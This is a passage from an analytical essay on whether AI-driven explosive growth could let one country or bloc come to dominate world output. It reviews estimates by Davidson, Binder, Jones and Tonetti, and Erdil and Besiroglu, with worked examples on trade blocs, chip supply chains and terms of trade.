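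One commenter asked whether military dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, not on the lead in years. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". Measuring the lead in ideas doesn't restore his original argument, though. His three-year lead was decisive only because, in a world moving ten times faster, it would contain 30 years' worth of industrial-age progress. If ideas are mostly public, a project that is three years ahead before the speed-up is only about four months ahead after it, plus whatever it gains from new ideas it keeps private. That lead still amounts to roughly a tenth of the progress it needs.

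### How far the two arguments agree

Davidson's growth argument has the same structure as the case in which every project keeps all its ideas to itself, with countries in place of projects and output in place of ideas. In both, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead while its lead in ideas or output grows. Kokotajlo's corrected argument and Davidson's 2025 argument agree on this, and the mathematics is sound.

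They also agree, in effect, about what would stop the leader's advantage from growing. The advantage depends on T/D, the lead in years divided by the doubling time, so it grows only if the lead shrinks proportionally more slowly than the doubling time. With Davidson's 14-year lead and a doubling time of 23 years, the leader starts with a 60 percent share. If the doubling time falls to two years and the lead stays the same, that share rises to 99 percent. If the lead shrinks to five years, the share rises to 85 percent. If the lead shrinks in the same proportion as the doubling time, to a little over a year, the share stays at 60 percent.

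If countries share all technology and reinvest the same fraction of their output, an early lead does not widen. A country's stock of machines grows at a rate equal to the fraction of output it reinvests times its output per machine, so these countries all grow at the same rate, whatever their size. World growth can still accelerate by any amount, with b well above 0 for the world as a whole, while b between countries is 0 and each country's share of world output stays constant.

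That distinction also limits how far history supports the argument. Kremer found that growth rose with population for humanity as a whole, where ideas spread between societies, if slowly. It doesn't follow that larger countries outgrow smaller ones. China had the world's largest economy in 1820 and then lost most of its share of world output. A larger economy grows faster, in Davidson's sense, only if its technology depends mainly on its own output and doesn't spread to others.

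### The assumptions still to test

The simple version of the argument assumes that countries do not trade. If they do, what matters is the combined size of the countries trading with each other. For example, if the United States has size 25, the rest of the world has size 75, and b = 1, and the other countries trade freely with each other but not with the United States, then the rest of the world grows three times as fast and ends up with nearly everything.

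Davidson's case also assumes that followers do not copy the leader. He considers this its weakest point, and he and Kokotajlo have since disagreed about whether copying would speed up as much as invention does.

The argument also assumes that resources never run out. Suppose that in the hyperbolic example neither country can produce more than 150, because of land, energy or the limits of technology. The leader reaches 150 in year 33, when it has 98 percent of the total, and stops growing. The follower is still 16.7 years behind, so it reaches 150 just before year 50, and each country then has half. Davidson accepts that the others will catch up with a leader whose growth ends at the limits of technology, unless it has used its lead to take resources that they can't get back.

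## Could AI make an economy grow fast enough?

An early lead turns into a large share of world output only if output doubles several times before the followers catch up. Davidson's argument therefore needs an economy that doubles every couple of years or faster. Rich economies now take about 30 years to double, and even China's rise was far too slow. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put its sustained growth at around 10 percent a year, with bursts of around 15 percent. At 10 percent, output doubles about every seven years.

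The main reason to expect faster growth from AI is that it could let a country manufacture workers, which nobody can do today. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machines. Building far more factories would be pointless, because nobody would be free to work in them. A country whose workers were machines could reinvest much more of its output.

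### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Davidson and his Forethought colleague Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. They expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. AI can learn office work from documents and screen recordings, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but would need years to build millions of robots.

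In the first stage, AI does the cognitive work and people do the physical work. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems coach them in real time and reorganise their factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They attribute a factor of two to better workers, since the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and a factor of three to better organisation, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers moving into manual jobs would double output again, for a total factor of 12, which they round down.

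The factor of three seems too high. Top firms often have better equipment and more valuable products as well as better managers, and coaching doesn't provide the equipment or the products. Doubling the number of workers also doesn't double output if they have the same machines. Still, if American GDP did rise tenfold while every other country's stayed the same, the American share of world output would go from 25.5 to about 77 percent, before anyone had built a self-replicating factory. But this stage needs little more than phones and access to good AI, so other countries might not be far behind.

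In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and robot factories make more robot factories. No single robot has to copy itself. A network of factories only has to make, between them, every part and machine that the network contains. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed in two ways:

- American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If they had made nothing but more buildings and machines, they would have needed about two years to double their stock. Davidson and Hadshar think that superhuman management could cut that time by a factor of two to four.
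- A humanoid robot that cost $100,000, worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average labourer would do about $240,000 of work a year, and so would pay for itself in five months. But today's robot prices assume that the factory lasts many years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the builders would need new factories all the time and would have to recover their cost much sooner. With that correction, and another for cheap AI labour in robot-making, the estimate comes out at about a year or less.

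For comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from the atomic scale up. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double within hours, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat days or weeks as the limit on how fast physical production could double. Flies and rats show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but they don't make computer chips, which an AI economy would need.

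How soon the second stage would give way to such fast growth depends on how quickly robots get cheaper as producers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar infer from other industries that the stock of robots would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. In the equation g = kY^b, with Y as the stock of robots, that means a b between 0.2 and 1. If it took three doublings, the figure for the economy as a whole, b would be a third. Starting from one doubling a year, the stock would then be doubling every month after about four years, when it would be about 1,700 times as large. That is almost eleven doublings, and nobody knows whether the trend in costs would hold for that long.

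### Reading a growth rate off an input-output table

Binder's estimate uses more detailed data. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry, and companion tables record each industry's machines and buildings. Together they show how fast an economy could grow if it used its output only to expand.

Suppose an automated economy has just two industries, steel and machines, and counts its robots as machines. Making $1 of steel a year takes $2 worth of machines. Making $1 of new machines a year takes 50 cents of steel and $1 worth of machines. Making $100 of new machines a year therefore takes $50 of steel and $200 worth of machines, half in the steel mills and half in the machine factories. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, $20 of the new ones replace them and the other $80 enlarge the stock by 40 percent. Output therefore grows 40 percent a year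 and doubles about every two years.

The growth rate depends on the balance between the industries. If the same $200 of machines were split so that the mills had $150 and the factories $50, the mills would make more steel than the factories could use, and the factories would make only $50 of new machines a year. After replacing the worn-out ones, the economy would grow by 15 percent. Longer hours raise growth. If every machine ran twice as long, $100 of machines would do the work of $200, and the balanced economy would grow by 90 percent a year. Consumption lowers growth. In the original example, if people took $40 of the new machines for their own use, growth would drop from 40 to 20 percent.

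With hundreds of industries the calculation is the same, but it needs a computer. Let x be the list of every industry's output. Each industry's output has to cover the materials that other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out capital and the growth of the capital stock:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here A holds the materials needed per dollar of output, D holds the replacements, K holds the machines and buildings, and g is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest g that some mix of industries can sustain.

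Binder sets out the full method in *AI Industrial Takeoff*, which he revised in May 2026. He uses American data on 398 industries, most of it from 2017, and adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people. He also doubles the amount of equipment that mining needs and allows for construction delays. In his model, output doubles every 1.2 years if factories run at emergency levels, and every nine months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, those times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Tables for 18 other industrial countries give broadly similar results.

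Estimated growth remains fast under some fairly harsh assumptions. With robots and computing ten times as expensive, output still doubles in just over two years at today's working hours. Metals matter surprisingly little. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, and in an economy ten times as large, mining copper might take more than three times as much equipment per tonne. But mining is only about 1 percent of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil, however, would run short once the economy reached about four times its current size. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

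One commenter on Binder's post argued that chip-making might be the real bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up too small a part of the capital stock, but he conceded that his data might hide such a bottleneck inside a broader industry. This is a weakness of the method, because the tables record how many dollars of equipment an industry holds and can't show whether the few firms able to make a particular machine could double their production every year.

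It would also take years to reach these rates, because today's economy makes too many services and consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, while the old economy also invests a fixed share of GDP in it. If the sector can grow at 59 percent a year, continuously compounded, and capital is worth three years of the output it produces, total output first doubles after about six years when the old economy invests 5 percent of GDP. At 20 percent, it takes about four years. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, with electricity generation doubling in four years and again in the next two.

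The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them towards their first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both calculations also divide the output of American industry by the capital it uses. The estimates still give good reason to think that machines could reproduce themselves in a year or two if no step needed a human, but they don't show whether any step would. Most economists who doubt explosive growth focus on that question.

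### The tasks that AI cannot do

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti describe production as a chain of "weak links". They assume that every task is essential and that doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one task can substitute for another. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite.

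Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks and σ is one half. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the ten task outputs, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. If each task produces 1, total output is 1. If AI then does nine of the tasks in unlimited quantities while the same people keep doing the tenth, the nine reciprocals fall to zero, the average falls to a tenth, and total output rises to 10. If the people who used to do the other nine tasks all move to the tenth, that task produces 10 and total output reaches 100. Building more machines can't raise it further.

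In general, if people still have to do a share f of all tasks and the freed workers move to those tasks, output can rise at most by a factor of f^(−1/(1−σ)). Erdil and Besiroglu derive an equivalent formula. It gives these limits:

| Tasks people still do | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
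| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |

Automating the first half of all tasks thus raises output at most fourfold when σ is one half, while cutting the share of tasks left for people from 10 percent to 5 percent multiplies it by four again, so most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. Charles Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. He notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

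To estimate how quickly this might happen, Jones and Tonetti start with past automation in the United States. They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does, and that productivity growth in private business since 1950 would have been 87 percent lower if firms had automated no more tasks after that date. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, they project that growth will reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060.

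These dates are shaky. The draft is marked preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes much slower figures from an earlier draft, with output 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. The more robust finding is that growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of the framework but thinks automation will come sooner. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario.

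Binder answers the bottleneck objection by arguing that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, and that by then AI will probably have learned the last tasks. His 20-fold figure is the table's entry for 5 percent and σ = 0, the least favourable assumption about substitution. But he assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task is repairing equipment in a chip factory, most of them would need years of training.

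Binder also measures physical output, whereas Jones and Tonetti's model covers everything people pay for, including nursing, teaching and legal advice. An economy of mines, steel mills and robot factories can double without automating any of those services, so both could be right. A leader's production of steel, robots and weapons might rise a hundredfold while its GDP rose far less, because goods that everyone can make cheaply lose most of their value and the services people still perform get expensive. The leader's share of world GDP would then understate its share of the world's industry.

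One country could outgrow the others for a time even if a bottleneck prevented explosive growth. The United States would need to raise its output about 2.9-fold relative to the rest of the world to produce half of the total. If people still had to do a quarter of tasks and no task could substitute for another, output could rise at most fourfold. That would give the United States 58 percent of world output if other countries had automated nothing. Once they had automated the same tasks, their output would also rise fourfold, and the American share would fall back to where it began.

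### Nine other reasons for doubt

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine arguments against explosive growth (more than 30 percent a year). They assume AI can do most or all human work and ask whether each obstacle would still block such growth.

| Argument against | Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply | Would it block explosive growth? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments restrict AI | The rules would have to hold almost everywhere for decades | Unlikely |
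| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land more than 60-fold | Unlikely |
| AI automates tasks only gradually | The last tasks add the most output, so growth surges late | Unlikely |
| People cannot trust AI to do as they ask | This leaves some tasks to people, but probably too few | Unlikely |
| Research gets harder | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
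| Official statistics miss the growth | Past GDP estimates have shown no steady bias | Unlikely |
| Consumers prefer human work | Output could rise eightfold even if people had to do a quarter of all tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The economy is still very far from them | Very unlikely |

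Even if each of the five obstacles is unlikely to block explosive growth, there can be a high chance that at least one will. If each had an independent 15 percent chance, the chance that at least one would block it would be about 56 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true figure is lower because the obstacles would tend to be correlated. AI good enough to get around one would probably get around others. They conclude that, given AI that can do nearly everything, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", and they consider any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. Their estimate is somewhat higher than that of Davidson's 2021 report, which by their account tentatively gave a 30 percent chance under a similar condition.

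Gradual automation seems the most troublesome of the nine. Even a 10,000-fold rise in world output would mean growth of only about 12 percent a year if it were spread evenly over 80 years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that 30 to 40 years is the slowest plausible transition. They concede that general-purpose robots might be especially hard to build, and their case for a short transition relies largely on earlier studies of how much computing power full automation would need.

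On regulation, they cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, among others. They answer that governments will find AI harder to forgo than nuclear power because it offers far more wealth as well as military strength. In later work that Jones and Tonetti cite, Benjamin Jones suggests that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even if AI automates research. This matters most for the claim that growth keeps accelerating, which depends on research getting faster. Binder's yearly doubling assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers.

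The economist Philip Trammell argues that innovators may need a temporary monopoly to make research worth paying for. A firm that spends $1 billion on a better robot has to sell it above the cost of production for long enough to recover the money. If AI lets rivals copy the design within weeks, the price drops to the cost of production and the firm loses most of its $1 billion. Research could then slow down just as AI made it cheap, unless patents, secrecy or public money protected the people who paid for it. Like the research bottleneck, this slowdown could keep growth from accelerating much beyond a yearly doubling, but it would not prevent automated factories from building more of the machines that already exist.

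### Forecasts and growth so far

Most published forecasts concern AI that helps people work, and they are much smaller than these figures. Those collected in the Council of Economic Advisers' January 2026 paper range from about 1 to 45 percent in added GDP.

| Forecast | Extra GDP because of AI | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.9 to 1.6% | 10 years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 1.5% | 10 years |
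| Oxford Economics (2024) | 1.8 to 4% | 8 years |
| McKinsey (2023) | 2.4 to 4.1% | Long run |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% | 10 years |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (2025) | 1 to 15% | 10 years |
| Alonso and colleagues (2022) | 4.7 to 19.5% | Long run |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | 20 to 45% | 10 years |

These are one-off increases in the level of GDP. Spread over ten years, even the largest would add less than four percentage points a year to growth. If the United States gained the full 45 percent and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise from 25.5 to about 33 percent.

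The Council also cites a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45 percent *every year*, rather than over a decade, once AI can do all human tasks. At that rate, output doubles in less than two years. The Council says that such AI falls outside its analysis. The two figures differ almost entirely because the estimate of 45 percent in a decade assumes that people still have to do part of the work.

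Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer growth from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 come to about $755 billion. The Wachters reason that this investment makes financial sense only if the AI industry becomes about 2.7 times as productive, which alone would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. In their most extreme scenario, with further leaps of the same size, the gain is 58 points, although their introduction gives about 40. They expect long-run growth to average about 7 percent a year, with very wide uncertainty. These estimates assume that the companies are investing wisely, and companies have been wrong before. AI investment is on course to reach 2.4 percent of GDP in 2026, compared with a peak of about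 1.5 percent a year for American telecommunications firms in the late 1990s, shortly before their industry crashed.

So far AI has shown up in the national accounts mainly as construction and equipment. In the first half of 2025, AI-related investment added to American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent, according to the Council, which thinks this seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. That is doubtful, because six months at that rate adds only about 0.65 percent to GDP, and a data centre counts as output when it is built, whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for it. In the fourth quarter of 2025, real GDP was 2.2 percent higher than a year earlier, which is no faster than usual growth. The Wachters attribute about a fifth of that increase, or 0.4 points, to AI investment, and note that companies' investment in equipment would have shrunk without it.

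AI's effect on productivity growth will probably be slow to appear. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026) treats productivity as a lagging indicator, since much of the gain of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. Forecasts of AI's near-term contribution also differ widely. Jones and Tonetti report one estimate of less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade and another, by economists who questioned its assumptions, of 0.7 points. Ordinary growth in 2025 is therefore weak evidence against a later acceleration, and no evidence for one. If Charles Jones is right that most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, growth would look ordinary until quite late in any case.

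### How fast is fast enough?

Suppose that the rest of the world grows by 3 percent a year and that only the United States, starting from 25.5 percent of world output, reaches one of the faster rates. The growth-gap formula then gives these times:

| Source of the growth rate | Growth a year | Doubling time | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter and Wachter, long-run average | 7% | 10 years | 28 | 86 |
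| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case in 2040 | 13% | 5.7 years | 12 | 35 |
| Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | 5 | 14 |
| Hanson, AI does every task | 45% | 1.9 years | 3 | 10 |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 52% | 20 months | 3 | 8 |
| Binder, nearly all output reinvested | 100% | 1 year | 2 | 5 |

The last two rows leave out the years the economy would need to switch to making machines. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, American growth never exceeds 3 percent before 2075, so the country's share would not rise. At 7 percent a year, the United States would have to keep a technology to itself for almost three decades to reach half of world output. Pulling away within a decade or so takes growth of roughly 30 percent a year or more, which only full or nearly full automation yields. Binder, Davidson and Hadshar expect such growth once AI can do all human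 work, and Erdil and Besiroglu give it even odds. Jones and Tonetti's fast case also reaches that rate, but later, as the economy approaches its explosion around 2060.

Different rates of saving could open a gap even without a lead in technology. *AI Industrial Takeoff* describes two equal countries that could both grow at 80 percent a year, continuously compounded, if they reinvested everything. If one does and the other reinvests only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. If the United States reinvested everything and all other countries only half, its share of world output would pass half in less than three years. The others could close that gap by consuming less, and Binder expects competition to push countries to do so.

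If everyone automates, the leader's share again depends on how many times its output doubles during its head start. If output doubled every year, the two-year head start that Binder considers would give the United States about 58 percent of world output. Reaching 90 percent would take a lead of almost five years.

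## Can a leader outgrow the partners it trades with?

The calculations so far treat each country as if it used only its own factories and research. Countries that trade also benefit from each other's. A German robot maker can use Japanese motors, Taiwanese chips and American software, so its growth depends on what all four countries produce. This is why a United States with 25 percent of world output would fall behind the other 75 percent if they traded with each other but not with it.

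### The 50 percent threshold

In the Forethought essay, Davidson concludes that a country or bloc can outgrow everyone else only if it produces more than half of world output. It could then stop trading altogether and still be the larger and faster-growing side. A country or bloc with less than half could not do this as long as the others kept trading among themselves.

He also asks whether the United States could raise its share of world output above half by bargaining with other countries, and doubts it. If trade stopped, the American share would shrink towards zero, so American negotiators would have little to threaten anyone with. An obvious fair bargain would also divide the gains from trade so that every country's share stayed the same. A hundred years of trade have not given the United States a majority of world output.

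A leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else only if both sides turn output into growth equally well. In the equation g = kY^b, a country with better technology or a higher rate of reinvestment has a larger k. To outpace a rival group three times its size, the United States would need a k more than 3^b times as large as theirs. With b = 1, the value behind Davidson's charts, that is three times the rivals' k. With b = 0.25, close to the value that follows from doubling all inputs, it is 1.32 times. In that case, a country with a quarter of world output could outgrow the rest of the world with a modest technological lead.

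A narrow majority of world output also helps very little unless growth depends strongly on size, and a technological lead probably matters more. Suppose the United States and its allies, with 52 percent of world output, stop trading with the other 48 percent, and both sides have the same k. With b = 1, the bloc's output has to grow about 96-fold to reach 90 percent of the total. With b = 0.25, it has to grow about 1.7 million-fold, far beyond the thousandfold rise in energy use that Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible.

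### Getting past half

Davidson's first reply to the trade objection is that AI itself might lift the United States past half of world output. He relies on Britain's eightfold rise, which is weak evidence for the reasons given earlier. The argument from size doesn't support this reply either, because it favours the rest of the world over a country below half. The United States would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's through its technological lead alone before size worked in its favour. Davidson thinks this is more plausible if the leader prevents other countries from developing AI close to the frontier. He says the same of China, especially if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) requires a massive industrial build-out.

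His other reply, that the United States and its allies already exceed half, holds at market exchange rates but not at purchasing power parity.

A bloc could also split from within. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the world economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the remaining 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson suggests that members might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. A shared ideology such as democracy might also hold the bloc together, since no smaller group inside it would have a similar cause to unite it. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. He finds ideology and government power the most convincing answers.

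The allies have a more specific reason to hesitate than his example suggests, because the United States produces about 49 percent of the bloc's output (25.5 of its 52 percent of world output). If the bloc sealed itself off, a slight further American gain would put the United States in a position to outgrow its allies. European governments could reasonably ask what they would get in return for helping to cut off every other trading partner they might turn to.

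### The semiconductor problem

The growth equation treats output as a single quantity, but a country can't convert services like haircuts into computer chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture chips that American companies design. Davidson accepts that no country could make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. If the United States cut all its ties with other countries, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more advanced chips. An AI leader is unusually exposed to losing these suppliers because its AI runs on chips.

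A bloc that includes the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan would lack much less of what it needs than the United States alone, while China would lack a great deal. So the objection applies least to such a bloc, which Davidson thinks is the most likely to try to outgrow the rest of the world.

In Davidson's illustration, trade stops suddenly after AGI, when the United States already produces more than half of world output, and every country's output falls to a third. The American share stays above half because both sides lose the same proportion, and the United States goes on to outgrow the rest. The size of the drop and the assumption of equal losses are both guesses. The larger side might lose less, because the same trade is a smaller share of its output. If a leader with 60 units of output sells 12 to the others and buys 12 from them, trade equals 20 percent of its output and 30 percent of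 the others' 40 units. But the value of trade doesn't reliably show how much each side depends on it. If the leader can't make chips and its output falls to a fifth, or 12 units, while the others' output only halves, to 20, the leader's share drops to 37.5 percent and it falls behind.

A threefold loss takes about 1.6 doublings to make up. How much that matters depends on how fast the economy is growing.

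| Doubling time | Time to recover from a threefold fall |
| --- | --- |
| 30 years (rich countries today) | 48 years |
| 7 years (China's sustained rise) | 11 years |
| 2 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 year | 19 months |
| 1 month | 7 weeks |

Davidson makes the same point when he writes that a few weeks of slower growth may seem a very small sacrifice for economic dominance. He assumes that growth continues at its old pace after the break. If the leader lost its supply of new chips, its growth would probably slow until it rebuilt the chip industry, so the times in the table are minimums.

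Gradual decoupling spreads the loss over time, and Davidson considers it especially plausible. The table also gives the shortest period over which a leader could spread a threefold loss without its output ever falling, which is 48 years at today's growth rates. If output doubled every year and the leader decoupled over five years, its doubling time would lengthen from 12 months to about 18. The leader would also have time to build its own replacement for ASML, which should reduce the total loss, but its partners would have the same time to replace whatever they buy from it.

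### What the fallback position is worth

The leader may not have to stop trading. Davidson argues that a leader with more than half of world output could use a strong fallback position, meaning what it would get if negotiations failed, to obtain a deal that lets it keep trading and still outgrow the others.

Suppose the leader has 60 units and the others have 40, and a break in trade would cut them to 20 and about 13. Both sides would prefer any deal that gives the leader more than 20 and the others more than 13 to no deal. The others might pay the leader 5 units a year for continued access to its AI, which would raise the leader's share from 60 to 65 percent. But the leader might equally pay the others for continued access to chips, since each side would immediately lose about two-thirds in a break and so neither is favoured by those losses.

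If talks fail, the leader grows faster than the others and eventually produces nearly everything, so it can wait, whereas a country with 25 percent of world output sees its share shrink. The 50 percent threshold therefore matters even if nobody ever stops trading, because it affects who can credibly threaten to stop.

A deal of this kind also requires the others to care mainly about how much they produce. If they care only about their share of world output, no deal can benefit both sides, because whatever raises the leader's share lowers theirs. A finance ministry might accept a smaller share of a much larger world economy, but a defence ministry facing a rival with ten times its industrial output might prefer to see both economies shrink. Davidson's negotiated route therefore works better with customers than with adversaries, although he expects a US-led bloc to exclude authoritarian adversaries.

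### Selling what the leader has most of

A large share helps the leader in trade, but trade may also keep that share from growing. An AI leader has abundant cognitive labour, which most of its partners lack, while the partners own most of the world's factories, machines and mines. Davidson expects very large gains from combining the two. But when one input becomes abundant, its price falls, and the gains may go to whoever owns the other.

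Suppose the leader supplies all the cognitive labour, C, and its partner all the physical capital, K. A standard way to write their joint output is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = (½C^θ + ½K^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution. If many sellers compete to supply each input, each earns what one more unit would add to output. The ratio of the leader's income to the partner's is then (C/K)^θ. Let each side start with one unit and an income of 50, and let the leader's cognitive labour grow tenfold while the partner's capital stays the same:

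| σ | Joint output | Leader's income | Partner's income | Leader's income relative to partner's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the increase | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 17 | 165 | Falls tenfold |
| 1 | 316 | 158 | 158 | Unchanged |
| 2 | 433 | 329 | 104 | Rises about 3.2 times |

If σ is 0.5, a leader that does ten times as much work earns a third of what it used to. A tenth AI engineer advising the same factory adds very little, and competition pushes the price of each engineer's work down to what the tenth adds. In this model, extra cognitive labour makes the leader poorer whenever σ is smaller than the partner's share of their joint income.

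Nobody knows what σ would be for AI and machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) assumes a value below 1, on the grounds that every machine needs a person or an AI to operate it. That seems right for existing factories, but over a longer period, better designs could let fewer machines do the same work, which would raise σ. The paper also allows for AI that replaces human thinking in all essential tasks. In that case AI would also compete with the partner's engineers and managers, so the partner's gains would go to the owners of its factories while its office workers' pay fell.

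The leader can protect itself by selling less. With σ at 0.5, a single seller that owned all ten units would earn the most by selling just one, for 50. It could put the other nine to work with machines at home. Competing firms would not limit their sales this way on their own, but their government could make them, for example by taxing exports of AI services.

### What trade has done to fast growers

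*The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) describes a similar effect in ordinary growth. It uses trade to explain why the gaps between rich and poor countries stayed roughly stable between 1960 and 1990. In its model, a country that did not trade could keep growing richer by building more machines. With trade, each country specialises in its own products. A country that accumulates machines faster than average exports more of its products, and its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, get worse. This lowers the return on new machines, and investment slows until the country, though richer than its partners, grows at the same rate as they do.

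This brake's strength depends on how easily buyers can switch to other countries' products. Acemoglu and Ventura estimate that when a country grows one percentage point faster through accumulation, its terms of trade worsen by about 0.6 points. At that rate, if a country tripled its income relative to the rest of the world while making the same products, the relative price of its exports would fall by about half.

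Falling export prices reduce the return on investment more in countries that trade more. If exports are 30 percent of income, as in many rich countries, halving their price cuts the return by about 19 percent. If they are 10 percent of income, the cut is about 7 percent. Acemoglu and Ventura note that the United States and Japan trade less than other rich economies, so falling export prices slow their growth less. When a country trades little, a small advantage can make it much richer than others. In their model, a country that can build machines a sixth more cheaply ends up 2.6 times as rich relative to the world if exports are 30 percent of income, 18 times as rich if they are 10 percent, and richer without limit if it doesn't trade at all.

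There are three reasons why this brake might not stop an AI leader.

- It is slow. With their baseline values, a country closes the gap to its long-run position by about 1.1 percent a year, which takes 60 years to close half of it. If the world economy grew by 50 percent a year (continuously compounded) and the same formula still held, closing half the gap would take about ten years, in which output would double seven times.
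- It works on countries that make more of the same products. In the model, a country that invents new products can sell more without lowering its prices. Acemoglu and Ventura found no overall relationship between growth and the terms of trade from 1965 to 1985, and the negative effect appeared only when they isolated growth due to accumulation. An AI leader would presumably invent a great deal.
- It weakens as the leader gets bigger. Acemoglu and Ventura treat every country as small relative to the world. Once a leader produces 90 percent of world output, the others' entire output equals only 11 percent of its own, so it trades little and loses little from bad prices.

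Estimates for today's AI show the same effect on a small scale. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with many countries and industries to project the gains over the next decade. In its central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head, depending on the country. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still gain, because imports from faster adopters get cheaper. According to SUERF's *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*, foreign AI can account for up to half of the total gains in some economies with low adoption. But countries that specialise in the industries most affected by AI lose competitiveness if they fail to adopt it. These projections assume that AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, so they give little indication of how large the effect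 would be after AGI.

Dominance looks easier in models without this effect. In Sytsma's simulations, the leader and the follower produce the same good, so the leader can expand without lowering its price. Some of the hundredfold income gaps in his results might shrink if the leader had to find buyers for its products.

### The German factory

Davidson uses the example of a German factory to explain why he expects trade to spread production around the world. American AI shows German workers how to use existing German machines to build new products, such as robots, so the manufacturing takes place in Germany regardless of who gets most of the gain. If only one American company has AI this good, it can charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gain. If several compete, the German company might keep most of it.

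An invented example shows how much depends on the price of the advice. Without AI, the factory adds $100 million of value a year, of which $60 million is wages and $40 million is profit. With AI, it adds $1 billion before paying for the advice, and running the AI in American data centres costs $50 million.

| Arrangement | Fee for the AI | German GDP | American GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several AI companies compete | $50m | $950m | $50m |
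| One AI company and the factory split the gain equally | $475m | $525m | $475m |
| One AI company charges all the factory can bear | $900m | $100m | $900m |
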